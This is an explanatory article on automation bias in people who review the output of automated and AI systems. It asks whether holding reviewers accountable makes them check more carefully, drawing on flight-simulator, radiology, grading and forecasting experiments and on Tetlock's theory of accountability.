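# Whether being held accountable reduces automation bias in human reviewers

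## Automation bias, accountability and the question

Automation bias is using an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The term comes from 1990s research on aircraft cockpits, and researchers now apply it to many kinds of work with software, such as reading medical scans alongside an image classifier or checking marks that an AI system has given to students. A reviewer is a person who sees an automated system's output and can accept, change or reject it.

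Organisations that adopt such systems often rely on the reviewer as a safeguard. Rigissa Megalokonomou, an economist at Monash University, gives the usual reassurance in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work". A common proposal to make this check more reliable is to hold reviewers personally accountable for their decisions, in the hope that they will look harder if they may have to explain an approval. Whether this works depends partly on why reviewers fail to check.

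### Omission, commission and verification

*Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described two kinds of error that follow from the bias. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, someone who relies on a spelling checker sends a letter with "form" where they meant "from" because the checker did not underline it. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation despite available contrary information. For example, a driver follows a navigation system into a one-way street, past a visible no-entry sign.

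Verification means checking a system's output against other information before acting on it, such as by rereading the letter or looking at the sign. Omission errors are harder to prevent this way because, when the system is silent, the reviewer has to keep looking without a prompt or a recommendation that shows what to compare.

Either error counts as bias only when contrary information is accessible. In their philosophical analysis *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) contrast a pilot who follows a wrong instruction despite visible discrepancies on the instruments with one who does the same when no such evidence exists. They count only the first pilot as biased, and they also exclude cases in which an unreasonable workload makes the evidence inaccessible in practice.

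### A baseline from a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) examined how much difference an imperfect automated aid makes to people who could do the task without it. It compared people with and without the aid on the same events. The details of the design come from *Automation*, Skitka's 1998 final report to NASA, which funded the work.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, a display that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail, but that they could check it against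 the gauges and map, which were always accurate.

The eight flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and on another six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. It was therefore 94% reliable in announcing events and about 94% in its directives.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
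| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% of the same events for students without it. Almost a quarter of the aided group followed all six of the aid's wrong directives, and only one student followed none. The unaided group received no directives, so there is no control group for these commission errors, but the gauges and map showed the right answer each time.

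The aided students nevertheless did better overall. They gave about eleven more correct responses than the unaided students on the events the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. Skitka and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the published paper that unaided participants outperformed aided ones. This is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the NASA report shows that the aided students did better across all hundred events.

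### Professionals and current AI

The students, who used a joystick and took part for course credit, differ greatly from professionals working with AI. However, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the earlier experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) still describe it as a critical challenge in fields such as healthcare and law.

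Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with the help of AI suggestions, which the experimenters had deliberately made wrong in 12 of 40 cases. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

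A wrong suggestion might mislead people whoever makes it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested the effect of attributing the same suggestion to an AI instead of a person. The experimenters showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work in the teacher's own subject, already marked 5 out of 10, with a checklist showing whether each of the answer's five parts was correct. For some teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For others, only one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The experimenters also randomly varied whether teachers were told that the 5 came from a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the outcome was its distance from the fair mark.

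When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the mark was too lenient, the gap was about 1.9 points under the human label and 1.8 under the AI label, which was not a statistically significant difference. The lenient estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the harsh one. But a separate test on the pooled data found a significant difference between the harsh and lenient cases.

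Most of the error in this experiment had nothing to do with AI. Even with the answer key in front of them, teachers who believed a colleague had made the mistake stayed well over a point from the fair mark. The AI label added a smaller amount of error, and only for harsh marks. The teachers were not keen on AI grading, but Megalokonomou remarked in an interview for Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026) that distrust had not made them more vigilant.

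Neither the students nor the teachers had to explain a decision to anyone. The simulator sessions counted towards a course requirement whatever the score, and each completed survey earned 50 cents for a charity. Both experiments therefore show what reviewers do when they have little at stake, which is the condition accountability is meant to change.

### Why reviewers stop checking

Researchers usually offer three explanations, and accountability bears on them unequally.

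One explanation for automation bias is that people save effort. Checking takes attention, while accepting the system's output takes almost none, and the output is mostly right. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) quotes Skitka and her co-authors as saying that most people "take the road of least cognitive effort". The students' reports do not obviously fit this explanation, since those with the aid said they had tried as hard as those without it. But the questions were about trying to track better and respond faster, and a student could do both without checking the gauges to confirm the aid's directives.

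Another explanation is that reviewers trust the machine because they think it is a better judge than they are. The simulator results do not fit the simplest version of this explanation, in which reviewers believe the system hardly ever errs. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. But students who believed that following the aid made their responses more accurate made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.59).

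The remaining explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible and make less effort when they share a task with others or with a machine. Skitka asked the aided students whether the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map, and their agreement correlated with commission errors at 0.66. But the students answered after the flights, and someone who had relied on the aid throughout might well describe it that way in hindsight.

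Accountability could plausibly reduce automation bias by increasing effort and reducing the diffusion of responsibility. Reviewers who expect to be asked why they approved a result have a reason to pay attention to it, and making one named person answerable means responsibility is shared less. It is less clear why accountability would change how much reviewers trust the system. Expecting to explain a decision gives them no evidence about the system's accuracy, and reviewers who sincerely believe it is more accurate than they are can say so in their defence.

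Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which the reviewer never consults the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the reviewer pays attention to it and follows the system anyway. Their example of the strong form is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, alone and then with AI advice. The experts had therefore already done the work that accountability is supposed to motivate when they received the advice. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the advice, they abandoned their own assessment for a conflicting AI one. In 38 of these, about 7% of all 560, they gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one.

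A finding from Skitka's group, described in the same paper, suggests where each explanation applies. Believing that computers make better decisions strongly predicted compliance with wrong recommendations when all the relevant data was easy to see, but only weakly when people had to look for it. If that holds generally, accountability would help most where verification takes some work. It would help less in a setting like the teachers' experiment, where the checklist was beside the mark, although no one recorded whether the teachers had counted the correct answers.

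### Accountability, responsibility and felt accountability

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain and justify one's decisions to someone, with possible consequences. In *An accountability account*, a review of psychology and management research, Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) point out that a person has to believe they could be evaluated, might have to explain themselves, and might be rewarded or sanctioned as a result, even if no evaluation ever takes place.

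Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, whether or not anyone will ask for an explanation. Some authors use the word interchangeably with accountability, but those who separate the two say that accountability requires an audience outside the person. A radiologist reading a scan alone is responsible for reading it properly, and she is accountable if a colleague may later ask her why she passed it as clear. The distinction matters because much of what organisations do in the name of accountability, such as writing "the user remains responsible for the final decision" into a manual, assigns a duty without arranging for anyone to ask for an explanation.

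People may not feel accountable even when they have a real audience. Felt accountability is how answerable a person believes they are, which can differ from what they were told. Hall and colleagues describe it as "a state of mind, rather than a state of affairs". An employer can assign accountability but has no direct way to make someone feel it. In early automation research, Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on some pilots and not on others, and found no significant difference in performance. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to double-check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors. This finding came from a post hoc analysis, and it may only reflect that conscientious pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check.

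An organisation also has to choose what to hold reviewers accountable for. Process accountability requires them to justify how they reached a decision, while outcome accountability judges them by how it turned out. With an aid that is right nearly nine times in ten, a reviewer judged only on outcomes can accept its advice without checking and still look good most of the time.

### Three tests

Skitka's group tested accountability as a remedy in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) and published a fuller flight-simulator experiment in 2000. The idea still has advocates. Megalokonomou, for example, told Dolan that meaningful oversight needs "structured checks and clear accountability mechanisms". But the claim that accountability reduces automation bias combines three separate claims, and some could be true while others are false.

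Evidence on whether accountability makes reviewers check more has to come from their behaviour, such as how often they open the underlying record or consult the gauge before acting. Their own accounts of their checking are a poor substitute. According to Aviation Today, virtually all the pilots in one simulation shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning, but wrote afterwards that such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire.

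**Does the checking catch more errors?** A reviewer who checks a system's output may still miss an error, or may notice it and defer to the system anyway, as the pathologists in Rosbach's study did. An experiment that measures only clicks or time spent would count that reviewer as a success.

**Does correct output still get accepted?** An override, meaning a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, is useful only when the recommendation is wrong. The pathologists deferred to the AI 67 times, and their estimate improved in 29 of those cases. Accountability could also prompt defensive decisions, in which reviewers choose the option that is easiest to defend instead of the one they believe is best. Depending on the workplace, that might mean rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice. A student in Skitka's simulator who ignored the aid would have avoided all of its errors,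 but could still have expected about five fewer correct responses than the students who used it.

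## How expecting to justify a judgement changes the way people make it

Psychologists have run experiments on accountability since the 1970s, long before anyone tested it as a remedy for automation bias. Most of these experiments involved no machines. Participants gave political opinions, formed impressions of strangers or forecast world events, and some expected to have to explain their judgements afterwards. The results suggest when expecting questions will make a reviewer think harder about a decision, and when it will lead to agreement or excuses instead.

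### Three responses to accountability

In *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral dissertation on accountability, Sluga describes psychologist Philip Tetlock's theory as the most influential in the field. Tetlock assumes that people want the approval of whoever will question them and want to avoid unnecessary mental work. How they pursue these goals depends on what they know about their audience and whether they have already taken a position.

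When people know what their audience thinks and have not yet committed to a position, the easiest course is to adopt the audience's view. Managers who have to discuss performance ratings with their staff, for example, often set them too high.

When people do not know what their audience thinks, they have no obviously safe position to adopt, so they prepare by working out what a critic might object to. Tetlock calls this pre-emptive self-criticism. Organisations hope for this response when they make reviewers accountable.

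When people have to defend a position they have already taken, they look for reasons why they were right. Tetlock calls this defensive bolstering. In a business simulation by Fox and Staw (1979), decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger set up all three situations in one experiment in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989). They asked 325 participants for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They promised one group complete anonymity. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some knew nothing about this person's views, some heard that the person was consistently liberal, and some heard consistently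 conservative.

The experimenters also varied the order of the tasks. Some participants wrote down their thoughts about each issue before rating the policies, while others rated the policies first. Everyone knew before giving any ratings whether they would have to justify them.

Two coders then scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A text that only condemned the death penalty as barbaric scored 1. A text that recognised both the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3, and texts that also explained how such considerations were connected scored higher. The policy ratings also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more liberal views.

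| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Liberal ratings, thoughts first | Liberal ratings, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Person of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among participants who wrote first, those who did not know the other person's views produced the most complex thoughts. The gain was about half a point, so a typical text went from one consideration to a hint of a second. Participants who knew the other person's politics shifted their ratings toward them, and thought in only slightly more complex ways than the anonymous group.

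Accountability had the opposite effect on participants who rated the policies first. Whichever audience they expected, their thoughts were simpler than those of anonymous participants who did the tasks in the same order. Taking a position did not by itself simplify thinking, since the anonymous participants' thoughts were about equally complex in both orders. The accountable participants' thoughts were simpler even though they had known in advance that they would have to justify their ratings.

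Contrary to Tetlock's theory, participants adopted the audience's view only when they had time to think first. He had described adopting that view as a mental shortcut, so it should have appeared in both orders. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that these participants had tried to see the issues as the other person would, and had worked some of that perspective into their own view. Similarly, a reviewer could think hard about why a manager would accept a recommendation and sincerely come to agree with it.

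### More thought and better judgement

Political opinions cannot be marked right or wrong, so this experiment does not show whether more complex thinking was also more accurate. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, used a task with correct answers. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items from a personality questionnaire, predicted their answers to other items, and said how confident they were. Those who expected to justify their predictions were more accurate, and their confidence was more realistic. In the statistical analysis, more complex thinking accounted for both improvements. Simply making a judgement more important does not have the same effect, and researchers have found that it can make overconfidence worse.

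People often give too much weight to the evidence they see first. In a 1983 experiment with a legal case, Tetlock found that telling participants they would have to justify their verdict removed this tendency, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. Reviewers often see the system's recommendation first, so they would probably need to know that they are accountable before the case appears.

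Thinking about more of the evidence can also make judgement worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied (either 3 or 31). Others also learned that he was cheerful, that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. At least 80% of a separate group of students had rated each of these extra facts as useless for predicting grades. The experimenters told participants that the information might not be useful to them, and that they could predict the university average of 3.0 if they felt they had no basis for a prediction.

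In this task, people typically make an error called the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of the relevant one. Participants who were not accountable predicted a grade 0.58 points from the average when they knew only Robert's study hours, and 0.32 points from it when they also had the irrelevant facts. For participants who expected a recorded interview about their judgements, the distance fell from 0.62 to 0.11 points, a drop of more than four fifths. The same thing happened when the students estimated how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser.

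When the additional facts were relevant and supported the same conclusion, the accountable students made more extreme predictions than the others, so they were not just being cautious. They made more use of everything they read, useful or not. One student took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality and therefore of poor grades, while another took his short relationships as evidence of emotional instability. Similarly, a reviewer with a long case file could let irrelevant details reduce the weight they give to a clear discrepancy.

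In an experiment with 112 participants, reported in *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction*, Ruscio found that accountability was unrelated to accuracy, though under some conditions it improved how well participants judged their own confidence.

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence agencies, Tetlock and Mellers describe one reason why pressure might not improve judgement. Suppose analysts must judge which countries are secretly developing nuclear weapons, and some harmless countries behave much like the ones that are. Pressure won't help analysts separate cases that look the same. It may still change which mistakes they make, because an analyst who is afraid of missing a weapons programme will raise more false alarms. Similarly, an accountable reviewer might reject more of a system's recommendations without getting better at recognising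 the wrong ones.

### The conditions under which accountability helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research to establish when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. They concluded that only a few specialised forms lead people to think more carefully and self-critically. People are most likely to do so if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience that:

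- has views they do not know
- is interested in accuracy
- is interested in how they reach their judgement, and not in a particular conclusion
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

People who must justify a judgement find it harder to satisfy their audience without thinking carefully when they don't know its views, when it is well informed, and when they accept its right to question them. People who know the audience's views can agree with them, and people who face an ill-informed audience can get by with a plausible story. People who think the audience has no right to question them may insist on their opinion more strongly or lose interest in the task.

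Tetlock summarized the overall finding in an interview with Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*: "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." He added that the useful forms take patience to design. If reviewers are told only that they are accountable for their decisions, they will guess who will question them, when, and about what, probably from what they already know about their managers.

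Workplaces also differ from laboratories in that people usually know whom they have to please. *Do the Right Thing* was an experiment that simulated a meeting about an advertisement, with professionals from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate information.

Experienced professionals may also respond less to accountability because they already check thoroughly. Sluga asked 42 loan officers to choose the better of two fictional companies in a series of loan decisions, and recorded their eye movements. She told some of them to decide as if they would have to defend their choices to the bank's credit committee, and told the others that nobody would evaluate them. The accountable officers may have looked at slightly more of the information, but the difference was too uncertain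 to support a conclusion. Most officers looked at nearly everything on the screen, which left little room for improvement. The sample was also small and the committee was imaginary, so the experiment cannot rule out a real effect.

### Process and outcome accountability

An organisation that wants to meet these conditions still has to choose between process and outcome accountability. In most experiments on process accountability, participants expect to explain their reasoning in writing or in an interview. Experimenters usually tell those in the outcome condition that only their results will count, although some also ask them to justify the results.

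Tetlock and Mellers set out the case for holding people accountable for their process and the case for holding them accountable for results. People control how they work but often not what happens afterwards, so it can be unfair to judge them on results. Targets for results also encourage manipulation. At the food company H. J. Heinz, for example, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, and they produced the growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services. But process accountability can become a ritual in which people put their effort into looking rigorous. Judging people by results leaves them free to find methods that work better than the official ones.

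Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability. In 1996 Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked participants to judge other people's attitudes and to state how likely their answers were to be right. Participants who had to justify how they reached their answers gave more accurate probabilities than those accountable for outcomes. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which gives the batter a reason to try but doesn't help him hit the ball.

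Sluga doubts that this comparison was fair. Participants in the outcome accountability group competed for a cash prize for the five most accurate, which may have encouraged risky guesses. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also excluded a fairly large number of people from this group for failing a check on the accountability instructions, which could have biased the result.

*Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) examined tasks in changing conditions, where a standard rule is useful but sometimes wrong. Process accountability encouraged people to follow the rule too often, and outcome accountability encouraged them to depart from it too often. If an organisation's standard practice is to follow its AI system, process accountability could therefore lead reviewers to accept too many wrong recommendations, while outcome accountability could lead them to override too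 many correct ones.

The largest comparison came from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, followed 1,850 forecasters for ten months as they estimated the probabilities of world events, such as Russia annexing more Ukrainian territory before 2015. There were 137 questions, and forecasters could update each answer until the question closed.

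All forecasters in the main comparison took the same 90-minute course in good forecasting practice. The experimenters then randomly assigned them to process accountability, outcome accountability or an equal mixture of the two. Outcome-accountable forecasters received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, which happened about three times a month. Process-accountable forecasters received a monthly score for the quality of their work. Half of this score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament, such as updating forecasts often, citing sources and clicking on news stories. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning.

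Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. For example, if someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the average. The error scores were 0.277 for the outcome group, 0.297 for the mixed group and 0.330 for the process group, so the outcome group's error was about 16% lower than the process group's. The gap grew during the tournament.

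The difference between the two groups was much smaller among individual forecasters, who are closer to a reviewer working alone. Process-accountable individuals scored 0.018 worse on average, and a second measure of accuracy showed no significant difference. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on questions that appeared early in the tournament, and the outcome-accountable group did better only on later ones.

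In every group, forecasters who reported using the methods from the training were more accurate. The process group had the strongest incentive to use these methods but was the least accurate of the three. Habits associated with accuracy when people choose them freely may therefore help less when people adopt them to earn a score. An organisation that rewarded reviewers for opening the underlying records could have the same problem.

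Process accountability did make people better at explaining themselves. Other forecasters changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after reading the process group's written reasoning, compared with 8.2% after reading the outcome group's. Most of these changes were improvements, and the average improvement was about the same for both groups.

Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability in a separate part of the tournament. Accountable forecasters scored 0.282 and unaccountable ones 0.411, a much larger gap than the one between process and outcome accountability. However, the two groups were poorly matched, and the unaccountable forecasters had neither training nor feedback. The lack of training probably made little difference, since another group of outcome-accountable forecasters scored 0.269 without it. But we cannot separate the effect of accountability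 from that of regular feedback on accuracy.

### Why the results conflict

Chang and colleagues point out that earlier experiments on outcome accountability usually lasted a single session and used stable tasks in which good methods reliably led to good results. The tournament's forecasters instead worked for ten months on more than a hundred questions with clear answers, in a world that kept changing. Those judged on accuracy could try different methods and find out which worked. Their advantage grew over time, which fits this explanation.

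Process accountability encourages people to follow the official method, which is useful only if that method suits the task. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of the experiments that favoured process accountability, also points out what that research overlooked.

Part of the disagreement may arise because the effects are weak. Sluga repeated an experiment in which de Langhe and colleagues had found an advantage for process accountability. Participants predicted the popularity of phones from their colour, size, shape and keyboard layout, and learned the true figure after each prediction. Sluga also found an advantage for process accountability, but it was only about half as large as in the original and the statistical evidence was much weaker. The advantage was especially small when some of the features were unrelated to popularity. In another of Sluga's experiments, participants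 had to combine past data with feedback on their choices, and those accountable for outcomes did slightly better.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also failed to reproduce a well-known finding that process accountability makes people less likely to keep investing in a failing project. They found no difference between process and outcome accountability in either a direct replication or a second experiment with stronger instructions.

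Sluga considers three explanations for the conflicting results. The effects may really differ from task to task in ways researchers can learn to predict. The accountability in Sluga's own experiments may have been too weak to matter, since little depended on the evaluation. Or the effects may be small, very sensitive to context and about equally likely to favour either kind of accountability, while researchers and journals have mostly published the results that favoured process accountability. Sluga finds the last explanation credible enough to call for more replications.

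The evidence does not support a general preference for either kind of accountability. For people who review automated decisions, the better choice probably depends on how much reliable feedback they get. A reviewer who quickly learns whether each decision was right is like the forecasters, and could learn from being judged on results. Many reviewers do not get such feedback. Someone who wrongly confirms the refusal of a benefit, for example, may never hear about it unless the applicant appeals. Known outcomes would be a poor measure of the quality of that reviewer's decisions, so it may be better to ask how they reached them, provided that a convincing explanation is not treated as proof of a good decision.

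### An application: a benefits officer reviews a refusal

Unlike participants in the flight-simulator experiments by Skitka's group, participants in the experiments described so far did not review a machine's recommendation. The following example therefore applies Tetlock's theory to an invented case and is not a research finding.

An AI system recommends refusing an application for housing support because the applicant's income, taken from last year's tax record, is too high. In a letter also on file, the applicant's employer states that the job ended two months ago. A benefits officer has to confirm or reject the recommendation, and can first phone the employer or look up recent payroll data.

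Suppose the officer will have to explain the decision to a manager who introduced the AI system and often praises its accuracy. The theory predicts that the officer will lean towards confirming the refusal. This could happen even if the officer reads the letter and thinks about it at length. When the participants in the 1989 experiment thought about an issue before giving their opinion, they moved towards the view of the person they expected to meet. The officer might similarly imagine the manager's reaction and decide that one letter is weak evidence against a system that is usually right.

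**An auditor whose views are unknown.** Now suppose the officer knows, before opening the file, that an independent auditor will question them, but doesn't know what the auditor thinks of the system. The auditor might ask why the officer refused help to someone who had lost their job, or why the officer rejected the system's recommendation because of a single letter. The officer can prepare for both questions by phoning the employer or looking up the payroll data. This is the version where the theory predicts more verification.

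Expecting to justify a judgement can also lead to dilution, where irrelevant details weaken the influence of relevant evidence. The file might mention that the applicant once missed an appointment and has moved house twice, neither of which affects whether they qualify. An officer who wants to be ready for any question might read something into these details and give less weight to the evidence that the job has ended.

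The officer may soon learn the auditor's views. After a few audits the officer will have some idea of which decisions attract criticism, and colleagues will share what they have noticed. If the auditor only questions officers who reject the system's recommendations, the officer is back in much the same situation as with the manager. An organisation could delay this by using several auditors and having them question both acceptances and rejections.

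Suppose the officer confirms the refusal without reading the letter, and the applicant complains a month later. The officer now has to explain a decision they have already signed. The theory predicts that they will look for reasons the refusal was correct, perhaps that the letter has no date or that the applicant could have sent better proof. Fear of blame or legal action could make this more likely.

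Telling the officer in advance that they may have to explain the decision might not be enough to prevent this. Participants in the 1989 experiment who rated the policies first also knew they would have to justify themselves, but their thoughts were still simpler than those of people who were not accountable. The order of the steps may matter more. Many forms require a decision and then the reasons for it, which encourages the officer to defend a choice already made. A form could instead require the officer to record the evidence for and against the refusal before choosing. Accountability to an unknown audience led to more complex thinking when people worked in that order.

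## Flight-simulator experiments on accountability and checking

Few researchers have tested how accountability affects people who work with an automated aid. In a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) searched for such studies and found only two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of research on AI risks, nevertheless lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts.

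### Accountability for what?

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), the larger of the two studies, tested 181 non-pilots, who each flew five trials of a simulated flight. In the same kind of simulation a year earlier, students with an automated aid had missed about 41% of the events the aid failed to announce.

As Skitka described it for NASA, the joystick task never stops and takes the most sustained attention. A gauge that enters its red zone returns to normal after ten seconds, whether or not anyone has responded. If all three gauges go red together, the correct response is to press a reset button. If the aid instead tells participants to press the button for a single gauge, those who obey at once make a commission error, even if they have handled the same event correctly many times.

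In the 2000 experiment a second monitor let participants check what the aid told them. Checking therefore took a deliberate act, and the experimenters could measure it separately from errors. They divided the participants into five groups and told each group something different:

- Their performance was not being recorded (the unaccountable group).
- They would have to justify their overall performance.
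- They would have to justify their accuracy.
- They would have to justify the speed of their responses.
- They would have to justify their tracking with the joystick.

Participants held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy checked the aid more than the unaccountable group did, who thought nobody was recording them, and made fewer errors. Those held accountable for speed or tracking checked less than the unaccountable group.

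The second result makes sense because the quickest way to respond to an announcement is to do what the aid recommends, and looking at another monitor takes time away from the joystick. These participants had good reason to neglect checking, because nobody was going to ask them about it. They may have worked just as hard as the accuracy group on what they expected to discuss.

Many workplaces resemble the speed condition more than the accuracy condition. An employer might tell reviewers they are accountable for the quality of their decisions, but question them only when they fall behind on their daily number of cases. If the simulator result carries over, those reviewers would check less than they would with no accountability.

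### From checking to fewer errors

Checking helps only if people act on what they find. Skitka's NASA report includes three experiments on this point, in which participants read about a problem with an aeroplane, a car or a nuclear power plant. A computer recommended one course of action and the gauge readings supported another. The experimenters gave participants both pieces of evidence, so they did not have to look for either, and told them how reliable each source was (99%, 80% or 50%).

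Under these conditions, participants showed no general preference for the computer. In the aeroplane scenario they followed whichever source was more reliable, even when a mistake could be fatal. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator were mostly failing to look at the gauges, rather than looking and then dismissing the readings. If so, anything that makes people look should prevent many of their errors, which fits the results for the overall performance and accuracy groups.

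But written scenarios with stated percentages and the simulator are both much simpler than most review work. Skitka's group usually told participants that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so participants could see at a glance when the aid was wrong. A pathologist who re-examines a tissue image can't be as certain, and the experts in Rosbach's study sometimes gave up a correct estimate they had already made. Accountability may therefore reduce errors less in work where checking produces another uncertain judgement.

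### The goal-setting objection

Parasuraman and Manzey pointed out in their 2010 review that specific performance goals could explain this experiment's result. Telling people that they will have to justify their accuracy leads them to expect questions, but it also shows them that accuracy is the goal. Simply asking participants to be as accurate as possible, without mentioning justification, might also have made them check more.

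If the goal alone produces the benefit, an organisation could get it by telling reviewers that accuracy matters more than speed, without interviews, audits or the threat of blame. It would also avoid the defensive behaviour that accountability can provoke.

The group that was held accountable for its overall performance is the best evidence against the objection, since its instructions did not single out any part of the task. However, besides not expecting to justify their performance, the unaccountable participants believed that no one was recording it, which gave them an unusually good reason not to bother. Most reviewers know that their employer logs their decisions. A fairer comparison group would have known that its performance was being recorded but expected no questions about it.

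Recording cannot be the whole explanation, because the speed and tracking groups also expected scrutiny and checked less. But the experiment cannot show whether accountability has an effect of its own, because no group was asked to be fast without having to justify its speed. Accountability might have made the speed and tracking groups somewhat more careful in general, while the emphasis on speed or tracking reduced their checking by a larger amount.

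An experiment could separate them by varying the goal and the accountability independently. The experimenters would ask some participants to put accuracy first and others to put speed first, and give the rest no goal. A random half of each group would expect to justify their performance afterwards. Everyone would know that the computer was recording them.

If goals explain the 2000 result, participants with the accuracy goal should check equally often whether or not they expected questions. If accountability makes people more careful whatever they are asked to do, those who expected questions should check more under all three instructions, including the one to be fast. If accountability strengthens whatever goal people have been given, expecting questions should increase checking among participants told to be accurate and reduce it among those told to be fast.

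The last possibility fits Tetlock's theory best, because each specific instruction in the 2000 experiment told participants what their audience cared about. On this reading, the accuracy and speed groups both focused on what they would be asked about, and the accuracy group checked more because checking helped with accuracy.

### Instructions without accountability

In another experiment in Skitka's NASA report, 144 students were told that their job was to perform correctly and accurately, but were not made accountable. This gives some idea of what goals and instructions achieve on their own. The students flew four trials, some alone and some in pairs, and their errors did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. In each case the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

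The students received one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and others learned that they had to. The rest also had to check, but the experimenters told them that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and explained what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them.

Students who had learned only that they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives. Those instructed that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages did not help either. But students who received the explanation of the errors followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. None of the training significantly affected omission errors.

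These results count somewhat against the objection. The first group had an explicit accuracy goal and still followed nearly two thirds of the wrong directives, about the same as the aided students in the 1999 experiment, who followed 3.92 of six on average. If hearing that accuracy matters were enough to prevent these errors, the figure would probably be lower. The comparison is loose, though, because the two experiments had different numbers of flights, and the experimenters may have stressed accuracy in 1999 as well. An instruction that covers the whole job also puts less emphasis on accuracy than telling people it is the one thing they will be asked about.

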